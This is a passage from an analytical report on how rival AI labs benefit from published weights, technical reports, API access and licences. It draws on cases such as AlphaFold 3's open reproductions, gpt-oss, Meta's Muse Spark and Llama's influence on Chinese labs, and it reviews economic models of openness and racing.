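The clearest case is AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs that predicts the shapes proteins form together with other molecules, such as DNA or a drug. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) presented the model on 8 May. Its supplement set out the algorithms in pseudocode, an outline that programmers can turn into working code. Researchers could use the model for free on a website for non-commercial work, but DeepMind did not release the code or the weights. That November it released the code for running the model, according to Abramson and colleagues' *Addendum* (2024), and let academic researchers apply for the weights.

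Other groups hadn't waited.

| Model | Developer | Published | Time after the AlphaFold 3 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | August 2024 | under 4 months |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, an American startup | September 2024 | 4 months |
| Boltz-1 | MIT researchers and partners in industry | November 2024 | 6 months |
| Protenix | ByteDance | January 2025 (paper) | 8 months |

HelixFold3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix all reproduce most of AlphaFold 3's functions, according to *AI-enabled protein design facilitates future plant research and crop breeding*. HelixFold3 and Chai-1 came out before DeepMind released any code. Boltz-1 appeared about a week after the code, too soon for its developers to have built and trained a model from that code. Protenix's developers had time to consult the code before they published their paper.

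Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, say that they began by reproducing AlphaFold 3 from the supplement and then looked for improvements. One formula struck them as unusual. In part of the network, the published version updates a layer's representation of the molecule, a, like this:

a ← A(a) + B(a)

Here A is attention and B is a further processing step. The Boltz team replaced it with two updates in a row:

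a ← a + A(a), then a ← a + B(a)

This keeps the old information and lets B work with the result of A. The team couldn't tell from the paper alone whether DeepMind had trained the model with the unusual formula or had written it down wrong, but they could test both versions on a small model and keep the better one.

Boltz-1 also needed less training than AlphaFold 3, the model it copied. It trained for 68,000 steps of 128 examples each, or 8.7 million examples in total, while AlphaFold 3 trained for nearly 150,000 steps of 256 examples each, or about 38 million. Wohlwend and colleagues credit their own improvements with some of the reduction, though they didn't have the resources to test each change at full size.

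Boltz-1's developers compared it with AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 on 541 recently determined structures and 66 from a 2022 prediction contest. The three models were about equally accurate. AlphaFold 3 had a slight lead overall, which the developers attribute to extra training data on DNA and RNA. For proteins that bind to each other or to small molecules, the differences were within the margin of error. The developers also checked whether the predicted structures obeyed basic physics, for example that chains of atoms don't run through each other. AlphaFold 3 passed every check in about 58% of cases, Boltz-1 in 43% and Chai-1 in 27%. An updated Boltz-1, which corrects such errors while it generates a structure, passed in 97%.

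Outside tests show a larger gap on some problems. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* finds that AlphaFold 3 generally beats Boltz-1 and Chai-1 at predicting how antibodies and immune-cell receptors attach to their targets. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* reports that AlphaFold 3 succeeds on 47.9% of antibody problems in the FoldBench test, well ahead of the other models, which also include HelixFold3 and Protenix.

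Researchers disagree about whether the followers have since closed this gap. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* places Boltz-2, the successor released in June 2025, slightly below AlphaFold 3, while *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* reports that Boltz-2 does better, notably on antibodies. The two draw on different tests, so both could be right. Boltz-2 also predicts how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein, which matters greatly for designing drugs, and *Boltz-2* presents this as the model's main advance over AlphaFold 3. So followers who had only the paper roughly matched the original on most tasks within about six months, and went beyond it in one area within about a year.

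The later release came too late to help train the three earliest copies, but it let the Boltz team run AlphaFold 3 on exactly the same inputs as its own model, which made the comparison fairer.

But some of the followers had a head start. Baidu had already rebuilt the previous AlphaFold in its own software, as *HelixFold* (2022) describes, and several members of the Boltz team had worked on an earlier model of how drugs bind to proteins. DeepMind also gave people a strong reason to copy AlphaFold 3 by barring commercial use. Wohlwend and colleagues advertise Boltz-1 as the first fully open model with AlphaFold 3's accuracy that companies can use. If DeepMind had released the weights for every purpose in May 2024, fewer groups might have bothered to train their own, and DeepMind might now have fewer competitors who know how to build such a model.

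### Would it work for a language model?

If a developer publishes a report but withholds the weights, rivals probably can't reproduce a large model as quickly as a small one. AlphaFold 3 has well under a billion weights, so a university team with a few partners could afford to train something similar. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion, and a lab with only its report would still need millions of GPU hours to train a similar model. Meta, which has far more money than most rivals, took 23 months to release its copy of GPT-3.

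The teams copying AlphaFold also had nearly the same data as DeepMind. Biologists deposit their structures in a public archive, and Wohlwend and colleagues trained on entries up to the same cut-off date as DeepMind, 30 September 2021. They added about 270,000 structures from an open dataset that the OpenFold project had prepared for distillation. A lab copying a language model, by contrast, has to assemble trillions of tokens using a description of the data that may be as vague as DeepSeek's.

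The comparison works better for the cheaper stages of training. DAPO took about two months to turn R1's incomplete report into a working method, using an existing base model and public maths problems. In both cases the followers had a good description, a public test and an experiment they could afford to repeat.

### Weights with a thin report: gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes their design in detail but gives very little information about their training. These are the main points for the larger model.

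| | What OpenAI disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 36 layers, 128 experts per layer, 4 chosen per token, 64 attention heads | little of importance |
| Tokenizer | the complete tokenizer, with 201,088 tokens | the text used to build it |
| Pretraining data | "trillions of tokens" up to June 2024, with a focus on science, code and general knowledge | the sources, the mixture and the exact amount |
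| Pretraining run | 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips | the learning rate, batch size and schedule |
| Reinforcement learning | techniques similar to those for its o3 model | the algorithm, rewards and questions |
| Weights | the finished models | the base models |

The architecture is mostly conventional. OpenAI used the same four published components that Llama 2 had combined two years earlier. It also limited attention in alternate layers to the most recent 128 tokens and let attention heads ignore all tokens when none is relevant. It was useful for rivals to learn that OpenAI had built a strong model without a radically new design, but they couldn't conclude that its best closed models share this architecture.

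The disclosed chip hours allow a rough guess at how much text the model processed. By the usual formula,

tokens ≈ hours × 3,600 × operations per second / (6 × active weights)

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If OpenAI's software achieved 10% of that, 2.1 million H100-hours would be enough to train on about 25 trillion tokens, and at 40% they would be enough for about 99 trillion. That fourfold range is little use to a lab planning its own training run, and the true token count could be even lower than 25 trillion if the hours include reinforcement learning.

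Outsiders also tried to infer the training from the model's behaviour. Jack Morris, who led the work on the SELECT method, had gpt-oss-20b generate 10 million texts from almost empty prompts. Most were about maths and code, and the model wrote problems and reasoned about them without being asked. This suggests that OpenAI's reinforcement learning concentrated on such problems. The texts are weak evidence about pretraining, because later training strongly affects what a model writes by default.

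Without a base model, a rival has to build on OpenAI's post-training or try to undo it. It also can't use SELECT to estimate the fine-tuning data, because that method requires subtracting one set of weights from another. Morris tried to restore base-model behaviour in gpt-oss-20b by leaving its original weights unchanged and training added ones, equal to about 0.3% of the total, on ordinary web text. The resulting model continued a passage of text instead of treating it as a question, so pretraining had left abilities that further training could bring out again with little compute. But Morris had not recovered OpenAI's base model, because the original weights still contained every change from reinforcement learning. Nobody outside the company can compare his model with the original base model.

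OpenAI also published most of the weights at low precision, about four bits each, which lets the larger model run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A lab that wants to train all the weights in the usual way must convert them to higher precision, and then needs about 1.9 terabytes of memory, or 24 such chips. A large lab can do this easily, but it is inconvenient for a university.

The best-documented way another developer has reused gpt-oss is to generate training data. In late 2025 Nvidia used gpt-oss-120b to write the solutions in Nemotron-Math, a dataset with 7.5 million worked answers to maths problems. The model suits this job because it scores 95.8% on AIME 2024 without tools and users can see its full chain of thought, which OpenAI hides in its closed models. Withholding the base model did not prevent this use. It may have made gpt-oss less attractive as a starting point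 for further training, but a lab could also avoid building on gpt-oss for other reasons, such as the small number of weights it uses per token.

### What a developer can hold back

A developer that wants the goodwill of an open release without helping its rivals too much can hold back some of its work. It can withhold the base model, as OpenAI did, which makes further training less convenient and hides much of the post-training recipe. It can publish no report, as Mistral did with Mistral Large 3. Or it can release an older model and keep the newest one private.

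Meta has moved toward the last option. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that releasing a model gives away little, because in a competitive field other labs have models that are nearly as good. A year later he told investors that Meta was struggling to decide whether sharing very large models is useful to many people or mainly helps competitors, as the Bengali news site বং-সময় সংবাদ reported in *মার্ক জুকারবার্গ কি ওপেন সোর্স এআই -তে ফ্লপিং ফ্লপ করছে?*

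Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 as a closed model and withheld its architecture and code, according to Quartz (2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, cited safety as the reason. Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta's Muse Spark as an 'Appetizer'* (2026) reports that the model set off internal alerts about biological risks during development, and that Wang said such risks are much harder to limit once people can download a model. In August, Meta promised to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, three days after unveiling two stronger closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026).

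The wait kept the design private for six months. In July, *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*, on the reference site systems-analysis.ru, listed the number of weights and layers, the tokenizer and the routing of experts as unknown. The October release disclosed such details. The model has 816 billion weights, uses 42 billion per token and picks 8 of 256 experts in each expert layer, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). DeepSeek-V3 also picks 8 of 256 experts, which hints at borrowing but doesn't prove it.

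By October the weights were also less useful to a rival. In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a programming benchmark where Kimi K3 scored 85, though it beat Kimi K3 on a test of using software tools. The Indian Express reports that Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 all beat Muse Spark Open on Terminal-Bench 2.1. A lab free to build on any of those three would save little time by switching to Meta's model. Some American companies might not have felt free to use them, because all three are Chinese. According to RedMonk, US officials had floated a ban in July on American companies using Chinese models.

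According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Wang says Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, and he expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open. So Meta knows it is helping foreign developers and has chosen which model to help them with.

Meta's delays between announcing a model and releasing its weights have grown. RedMonk finds that the company released some early Llama models' weights the same day, took 96 days for a later generation and never released those of Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model. RedMonk thinks early delays across the industry came mostly from safety reviews, while recent ones are more likely to be commercial. The reason for a delay doesn't change how much time a rival loses.

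### Licences and their limits

A developer can also publish the weights but restrict their use. These restrictions vary even between models from the same company. RedMonk notes that Moonshot gave Kimi K3 a more restrictive licence than K2. Alibaba released a version of Qwen 3.8 with 27 billion weights under the permissive Apache licence, but put commercial restrictions on the version with 2.4 trillion. Any company can therefore build on the smaller Qwen model, but may need Alibaba's consent to sell products built on the larger one.

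Muse Spark Open's licence protects Meta's own sales while letting other developers learn from the model. A business with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement before it offers the model or its derivatives through an API, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. The licence does allow developers to distil the model and train their own variants. Llama 2's licence was stricter and forbade using that model to train others, according to SoylentNews' *Meta's AI research head wants open source licensing to change*.

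A licence restricts rivals only where the developer can enforce it. Hosting is easy to notice because a company that sells access to a model has to advertise it. Users of a public product may also discover which model it runs on, as happened with Cursor. But a lab that runs a model on its own machines to generate training data may leave no visible trace, and reading the architecture from a configuration file leaves none.

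It also isn't settled whether copyright covers weights, as RedMonk points out, and a licence that relies on copyright fails if weights aren't covered. A developer could still argue that the user had agreed to a contract, but agreement is harder to show when the user got the files from a third party, and a contract is harder to enforce abroad. A restrictive licence therefore mostly slows down companies with a public product, a legal department and customers in countries where the developer can sue.

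### The channels compared

The table shows what a rival gets from each kind of publication on its own. "Weights" includes the finished model, its base model and the files needed to run them. "Report" means a detailed report like DeepSeek's on V3. "Paid access" means answers from an API, and "announcement" means a launch post with scores and a general description.

| Channel | Weights alone | Report alone | Paid access alone | Announcement alone |
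|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights to train further | **Fully:** the rival can continue training with any method | **Not at all:** the rival must pay for its own run | **Not at all:** the seller keeps the weights, even if it offers fine-tuning | **Not at all:** there is nothing to train |
| Outputs to learn from | **Fully:** text, reasoning and every probability, for as long as the rival likes | **Not at all:** a few printed examples are too few | **Partly:** text, but often no full reasoning and few probabilities | **Not at all:** a few showcase answers are too few |
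| Architecture and hyperparameters | **Partly:** the files show the architecture but not the learning rate or batch size | **Fully:** it gives both, apart from small details | **Partly:** tests can reveal a model's size, as with GPT-3 | **Not at all:** a general description leaves out the layers and settings |
| Training recipe | **Partly:** the weights give rough clues to the data | **Partly:** it explains methods, but rarely the data or most failures | **Not at all:** answers show the result of training, not the method | **Partly:** it may name the approach, as with o1 |
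| Evaluation targets | **Fully:** the rival can run any test on a fixed version | **Partly:** it has only the scores the developer chose | **Partly:** the rival can run tests until the seller refuses or changes the model | **Partly:** it has scores, but few details of the tests |
| Existence proof | **Fully:** anyone can check the ability and the running cost | **Partly:** readers must trust the results | **Fully:** customers can see the ability for themselves, though not its cost | **Partly:** rivals have only the developer's claim |

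The entries for weights depend on what the developer includes in the release. If it withholds the base model, the first entry drops to "partly" for a lab that wants to do its own post-training from scratch. The entries for reports assume far more detail than OpenAI gave in its GPT-4 report. For a report with as little detail as that, most of them would be "not at all".

Entries marked "partly" can differ widely in their value to a rival lab. Paid access opens the outputs channel only partly, but the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax could be worth far more than an announcement's hint about the training recipe. The entries also don't show when information was published. A detailed report and a configuration file may reveal the same number of layers, but the report doesn't help a rival on that point if the file came out months earlier.

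### Would papers have opened it anyway?

People who think that weights add little can cite the third column as evidence. If a report discloses the model's design and much of its training recipe, withholding the weights preserves only part of the developer's lead. This argument assumes that the developer would have published the same report even if it had withheld the weights.

The invented example from the beginning shows how much depends on this. A rival needed 18 months if the developer published nothing, 12 with the report and 9 with both. Let q be the probability that a developer that withholds its weights still publishes the report. The decision to release both then saves the rival, on average,

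q × (12 − 9) + (1 − q) × (18 − 9) = 9 − 6q months.

At even odds, for example, that comes to six months.

Real developers have chosen every combination.

| | Detailed report | Few details of the training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights published | DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Olmo 3 | gpt-oss, Mistral Large 3 |
| Weights withheld | GPT-3, AlphaFold 3 at first, Kimi k1.5 | GPT-4, o1, Muse Spark at first |

A few chosen cases can't show how often labs release a model and a detailed report together, but they do show that a lab can do either without the other. The detailed reports on withheld models were also written in rather unusual circumstances. GPT-3 dates from 2020, before language models earned much money. AlphaFold 3 appeared in a scientific journal, where reviewers expect an explanation of the method. Moonshot was a young company that needed recognition when it described k1.5.

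Changes within a single company are better evidence, because more of the circumstances stay the same. Meta described Llama 2's architecture in a paper when it published the weights. With Muse Spark, it withheld the weights, the architecture and the details a rival would want about its training. According to The Decoder, Meta said only that a rebuilt training process, with changes to the architecture, optimization and data, had matched its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. OpenAI refused to give the size or hardware of GPT-4, but later disclosed the size, layers and chip hours of its open model gpt-oss.

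Deciding to publish weights could lead a developer to disclose more in its report. Anyone can read the architecture from the files, so leaving it out of the report wouldn't keep it secret. Users also need instructions, and a good explanation helps persuade them to build on the model. But both decisions may follow from a company's strategy. A lab that wants recruits and a reputation gains from publishing weights and a report, while a lab that sells access to the best model has reasons to publish neither. Meta had also hired new leadership and changed its plans between Llama 2 and Muse Spark. OpenAI may have felt free to describe gpt-oss because it had better models in reserve, including GPT-5, which it launched two days later.

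If strategy explains most of the pattern, a lab like DeepSeek might well have kept publishing its methods even if it had been forbidden to publish weights, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, saw little lasting value in secrecy. So q could be high for DeepSeek. It looks low for a company like OpenAI or Meta in 2026, which has kept quiet about its best closed models. If such a company published an open release with a full report, rivals could learn a good deal that they would otherwise have had to find out for themselves.

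Another lab's paper can also supply what a release leaves out, as the DAPO paper did for R1's first report. But the DAPO team started from Alibaba's published weights, and the Boltz team trained partly on data that earlier open projects had prepared. Without those releases, their papers might have come later or not at all.

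## Which rivals gain most from which channel?

The value of a channel depends on what a rival lacks. A detailed report does little for a team that could never afford the training run it describes, and downloadable weights do little for a company that already has a better model. This section compares four kinds of rival: a lab short of chips, a lab that has chips but has never trained a large model, a close follower, and a lab that is already ahead.

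### What each rival lacks

Weights are the result of computing that somebody else has paid for, so their value to a lab depends largely on how long the lab would need to repeat it. Training DeepSeek-V3's base model took about 2.8 million GPU hours. At the same efficiency, a lab would need the times shown below.

| Chips | Time to repeat V3's training | Time with a recipe that halves the compute |
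|---|---|---|
| 512 | 226 days | 113 days |
| 2,048 | 57 days | 28 days |
| 50,000 | 2.3 days | 1.2 days |

Downloading a model's weights saves a lab a fixed amount of computing, while the benefit of a better recipe grows with the computing a lab has, so small labs gain more from the weights and large labs from the recipe. A lab with 512 chips saves more than seven months by downloading V3, twice what it would save from the better recipe. A lab with 50,000 chips saves about two days, and it would have no reason to repeat V3 anyway, since in 57 days it could do 24 times as much training as V3 received. It also couldn't transfer V3's weights to a larger model of a different shape. A recipe that doubled its efficiency would help it as much as another 50,000 chips.

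A lab that builds on an open model starts behind the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap for each open model by counting the days from the public release of the first closed model that scored at least as well on an Artificial Analysis index to the release of the open model's weights. The gap was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. The best open model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had been 64 days behind at its release a month earlier and was 93 days behind by that date. The lab's own training takes further weeks, during which the leading labs continue to improve their models. The true gap may also be longer, because developers of closed models may reach a score privately before they release the model.

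A lab with chips but no experience will waste much of its computing time on failed training runs. In an invented example, suppose a run takes 60 days and has a 50% chance of success. The lab will need two runs on average, or 120 days. If a report as detailed as V3's raises the chance to 80%, the average falls to 1.25 runs, or 75 days. The lab can't learn from weights alone why a run failed, but they give it something to sell and a model to learn from in the meantime. Cursor used Kimi in roughly this way before it began pretraining with a partner.

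A close follower has chips and experience, and its own model may already be better than any it could download. It may lack only one method. The later R1 report, for example, gives DeepSeek's high limit on how far a token's probability could rise in one step in a single line, and a team that has everything else can try such a change within days. A follower can also use an open model as a teacher for tasks where that model beats its own, which may be why Meta reportedly learned from Qwen.

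The leading lab gains the least. If it downloads an open model, it gets one weaker than its own, and if it copies the recipe, it mostly gets the methods that produced that weaker model. It can still learn ways to cut costs, because labs with fewer chips have had more reason to look for them.

| Rival | Weights to train further | Outputs to learn from | Architecture and recipe | Scores and existence proof |
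|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short of chips | Large: skips a run it may not be able to afford | Large: small models improve a lot from few examples | Moderate: makes its few runs cheaper | Small: it can't pay for an attempt |
| Chips but little experience | Moderate: a product while it learns | Moderate: a teacher for its early models | Large: fewer failed runs | Moderate: a reason to spend |
| Close follower | Small: its own model is about as good | Moderate: useful where the open model is stronger | Large: may supply the one missing method | Large: it can act at once |
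| Already ahead | Almost none | Small | Small: an occasional saving | Almost none |

These ratings are judgements based on a small number of cases, and a lab can be ahead in one field and behind in another. A lab's position also changes over time, as happened in China.

### Chinese labs and Llama

In late 2022 Chinese developers were short of both chips and experience. The US government restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT the following month. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), reports that many Chinese labs at first built on Llama "and its architecture". Developers could reuse Llama's weights or just its architecture, and the brief links to an example of each. The Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca project trained Llama's weights further on Chinese text, so it did not have to pretrain a model from scratch.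 01.AI copied the architecture for Yi-34B but trained its own weights, which saved it only some design work.

The brief says this reliance didn't last long, though it gives no end date, and cites R1, released in January 2025, as a sign of China's strength. DeepSeek had already replaced much of the Llama design in May 2024. Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations releasing powerful open models by December 2025. On a leaderboard based on users' votes, 22 releases from five Chinese labs ranked above gpt-oss-120b, the best American open model at the time.

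Llama also lost its place as the usual starting point for other people's models. In September 2025 Qwen overtook it as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, and 63% of the new fine-tuned or derivative models published there that month were built on Chinese models. These counts mostly reflect hobbyists and companies building applications, so they are weak evidence of what large labs use in private. They do show that developers no longer needed an American model to build on. In 2026, for example, Cursor built Composer 2 on a Chinese model.

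Chinese labs did not stay dependent on Llama, even when they were short of chips. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have tighter compute limits than Alibaba and concentrate on one flagship model, yet all three pretrain their own. Mixture-of-experts designs helped them get more from their chips. Llama may have been most useful in 2023, when these labs were still learning to train large models. Nobody has measured how much time it saved them, and without its weights they could still have read Meta's papers or used weaker open models.

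### Did Llama help DeepSeek?

On 9 April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, told a US Senate subcommittee that Llama "has contributed significantly to Chinese advances in AI technologies like DeepSeek". Her written statement gave no evidence for this. In her written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), she said that DeepSeek's model and Alibaba's Qwen 3 were both built on Llama and would have been impossible without it. She cited an Amazon blog post about running "DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama models" as evidence.

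That post concerns two of the small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. DeepSeek had already built R1 on V3's base model, and used Llama only as the student. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company made the small models to give more people access to powerful AI while using less energy. The post therefore shows that DeepSeek used Llama's weights, but not that R1 needed them.

Wynn-Williams also wrote that the Chinese models use about a tenth of the computing power needed to run Llama. If so, this counts against her claim, because a model built from Llama's weights normally has the same architecture and needs about as much computing power to run. V3 uses 37 billion weights per token, whereas the largest Llama 3.1 model uses 405 billion.

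DeepSeek's own papers contain better evidence of a link to Llama. *DeepSeek LLM* (January 2024), its first general language-model paper, says the model's detailed design largely follows Llama's. But DeepSeek trained that model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. Whether Llama helped DeepSeek therefore depends on which channel is meant.

| Channel | What DeepSeek got from Llama |
|---|---|
| Weights to train further | The base for two small distilled models, but not for V3 or R1 |
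| Outputs to learn from | No public evidence of any |
| Architecture | Most of the design of its first model, much of which it replaced in V2 |
| Training recipe | Perhaps some guidance from Meta's papers, though DeepSeek chose a different learning-rate schedule |
| Evaluation targets | A model to beat: the 2024 paper compares DeepSeek's 67-billion-weight model with Llama 2 70B |
| Existence proof | Meta's report that a small model trained only on public data could beat GPT-3 on most tests |

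Only the two distilled models required Llama's weights. Meta's papers could have supplied nearly everything else in the table. The evidence supports the claim that Llama contributed to DeepSeek's early work, but not that DeepSeek's later models would have been impossible without it. Alibaba also pretrained Qwen 3 itself.

Wynn-Williams separately alleged that Meta had briefed Chinese officials on AI and other technologies since 2015. She added in her written answers that the company had shared expertise on data-centre networks, servers and racks. If this is true, know-how passed directly from person to person, and withholding Llama would not have prevented it. The alleged briefings began two years before the transformer existed, so the early ones can't have covered Llama's design. She may know about those first-hand, but according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), she left Facebook in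 2017, six years before Meta released the first Llama.

Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims" and said that it does not operate its services in China, according to CBS News' *Meta whistleblower tells senators Facebook worked "hand in glove" with Chinese government*. Neither statement addresses DeepSeek specifically. CBS News also quotes Meta spokesperson Andy Stone, who called the alleged role of one outdated American model irrelevant because China was investing enormous sums and its companies were releasing their own open models just as fast. The Hill's *Whistleblower tells senators that Meta undermined US security, interests* reports that Stone wrote this in 2024, in response to a Reuters report that researchers linked to China's military had built on Llama.

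Stone argues that without Llama, Chinese developers would have used something else. This is convincing for 2024, when Qwen and DeepSeek's own models were available, but less so for early 2023, when there were few good alternatives to Llama.

### The argument over withholding

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that China would gain little by stealing the weights of that year's models but a great deal by stealing algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training better ones. A good method helps with every later training run, even though any one model soon goes out of date. He estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, so two years of secrets would be worth about ten times as many chips. Mertens and colleagues' figure for the progress that all developers shared is somewhat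 lower, at 7.5-fold in less than two and a half years.

Aschenbrenner's argument about theft also applies to publication, and it implies that a detailed report can help a rival more than weights do. This is plausible for a close follower with plenty of chips. It is less plausible for a lab short of chips, which would still need enough of them for a training run even if the methods cut the required compute tenfold. He made an exception for the weights of a future model that could do AI research by itself, because a thief could use copies of it to find better methods.

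In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (July 2024), Mark Zuckerberg argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because foreign spies are skilled, most technology companies are poorly protected and a model fits on a thumb drive. (Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.) He concluded that if all models were closed, a few large companies and America's adversaries would have the best ones, while startups and universities would go without.

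This argument is strong for a capable state, but most rival labs can't steal a model. Even a state might need months to steal one and might not share it with every company at home, whereas publication gives all of them the weights on the same day. Aschenbrenner agreed that the labs' security was poor, but he wanted them to fix it. He and Zuckerberg therefore disagree largely about whether companies can protect their models without giving up too much. Zuckerberg also had a commercial interest in openness at the time, and Meta has since kept some of its best models closed.

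In July 2026, two years after Zuckerberg's essay, Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) made a broader case for open weights. Its 25 signatories include Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They argue that American leadership depends less on having the best model than on getting AI into factories, hospitals, schools and small businesses. They say open weights help because a company can adapt an advanced model without training one from scratch, keep control of its data and avoid depending on one supplier.

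The letter acknowledges that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But it warns that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas, and it asks policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models. That distinction was topical because the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude days before.

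The letter's signatories welcome faster rivals, at least American ones, because they expect competition to lower prices and spread the benefits. They don't discuss how much a foreign lab gains from the same download, so the letter leaves open whether a particular release would help DeepSeek more than it helps an American startup. Most signatories also stand to gain from open models. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run them, and several others build products on them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose best models are closed, did not sign.

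### Openness and the fight for customers

Economists have begun to model parts of this argument. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies an established developer that sells access to its model to a company, which adapts it for an application. The developer must decide how much to publish. In the second of two periods, an entrant offers the same company a competing model.

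Openness, η, covers weights, documentation, tools and licence terms. It makes the established developer's model easier to adapt, but the customer can later reuse much of the same public material with the entrant's model. The customer also learns from experience with the first model, and this know-how doesn't carry over. In the second period both developers charge the same low fee and are fully open, so these terms cancel and the costs of reaching a given quality are proportional to

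1 / (1 + kQ₁) for the established model and 1 / (1 + η) for the entrant's,

where Q₁ is how much people used the application in the first period and k is how much the customer learns from each unit of use. The customer stays if kQ₁ is at least as large as η. The following results use one set of values that Xu and colleagues chose for illustration, with a maximum openness of 1.5.

| Learning, k | Most profitable openness | First-period fee | Profit | What the customer does |
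|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.50 | 2.5 | 7.8 | Switches to the entrant |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 2.5 | 7.9 | Stays |
| 0.25 | 1.29 | 0.5 | 9.0 | Stays |

When the customer learns little from use, keeping the customer is expensive, so the developer publishes everything and charges a high fee while it can. When the customer learns more, the developer profits by publishing less and keeping the customer. When learning is stronger still, the developer charges a low fee to encourage heavy use, and the customer gains so much experience that the developer can be quite open again. A law requiring full openness can therefore backfire by leading the developer to give up on keeping the customer and raise its fee.

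The main channels in Xu and colleagues' economic model are architecture and shared software. The request to rename parts of Yi-34B to match Llama's is an example of such reuse. Xu and colleagues hold the quality of both base models fixed, and the savings from reuse go to the customer, so the entrant gains sales but does not get better at building models. Their model therefore leaves out further training of the weights, distillation, the training recipe, test scores and existence proofs.

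### Whom does withholding delay?

Commey compares actors who differ in how quickly they can get a substitute for a withheld model. If an actor has a constant chance of finding one, at rate λ per year, it is still without one after t years with probability e^(−λt). Releasing a model that is worth q to that actor therefore adds, on average,

q × e^(−λt).

The model concerns attackers and defenders, but its formula also works for labs. Suppose, with invented rates, that a lab short of chips finds substitutes at a rate of 0.3 a year and a close follower finds them at a rate of 4 a year, an average wait of three months. Six months after the release, the lab short of chips is still getting 86% of the open model's value from the release, and the follower 14%. After two years, the figures are 55% and almost nothing. A lab that is already ahead has a substitute from the start, so it gains nothing.

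The same reasoning applies to the capable state Zuckerberg describes. Commey considers an adversary that already has an equivalent model, perhaps through theft. Withholding the model then deprives defenders of it without weakening the adversary. But this conclusion depends on the adversary's model being as good as the withheld one, and it doesn't cover rivals without spies.

How much a rival gains from a release depends on what it can do with the model, as well as how quickly it could find a substitute. In one of Commey's examples, an actor finds substitutes four times as fast as another (2 a year against 0.5) but also gets five times as much value from the model. After one year, the release adds 0.68 for the faster actor and 0.61 for the slower one. A well-staffed lab could likewise gain more from a download than a small one, even if it would soon have had something similar.

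The model treats access as all or nothing and assumes that a substitute is good enough once the actor has it. These assumptions are more realistic for a company that wants to use an AI model than for a lab that wants to surpass it. The model also holds the release of data and training code fixed, so it can't be used to estimate what a rival gains from them.

### Could full sharing slow the race?

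In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) concludes that labs would slow down if every lab published all its findings at once. Gan's model covers the period in which AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists. Three identical labs each decide what share of their computing to spend on making AI models more capable. Faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three, but a lab that reaches the end of this period earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

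A lab in this model keeps slowing down as long as one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, the monthly risks added together, by more than a certain hurdle. For N racing labs the hurdle is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With the values 3, 0.25%, 0.075 and 0.5, this comes to about 8.3% a month. Under a rule that sets the same pace for all three labs, the hurdle is only r, or 0.25%.

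Full and immediate sharing also lowers the hurdle to r. Every lab receives each finding at the same moment, so none can get ahead, and speed no longer helps a lab win the prize. Each lab's research also moves all three forward together, so a lab deciding how fast to go weighs all of the added risk against its own gain from arriving sooner. When racing, it counts only a third of the risk that its speed adds.

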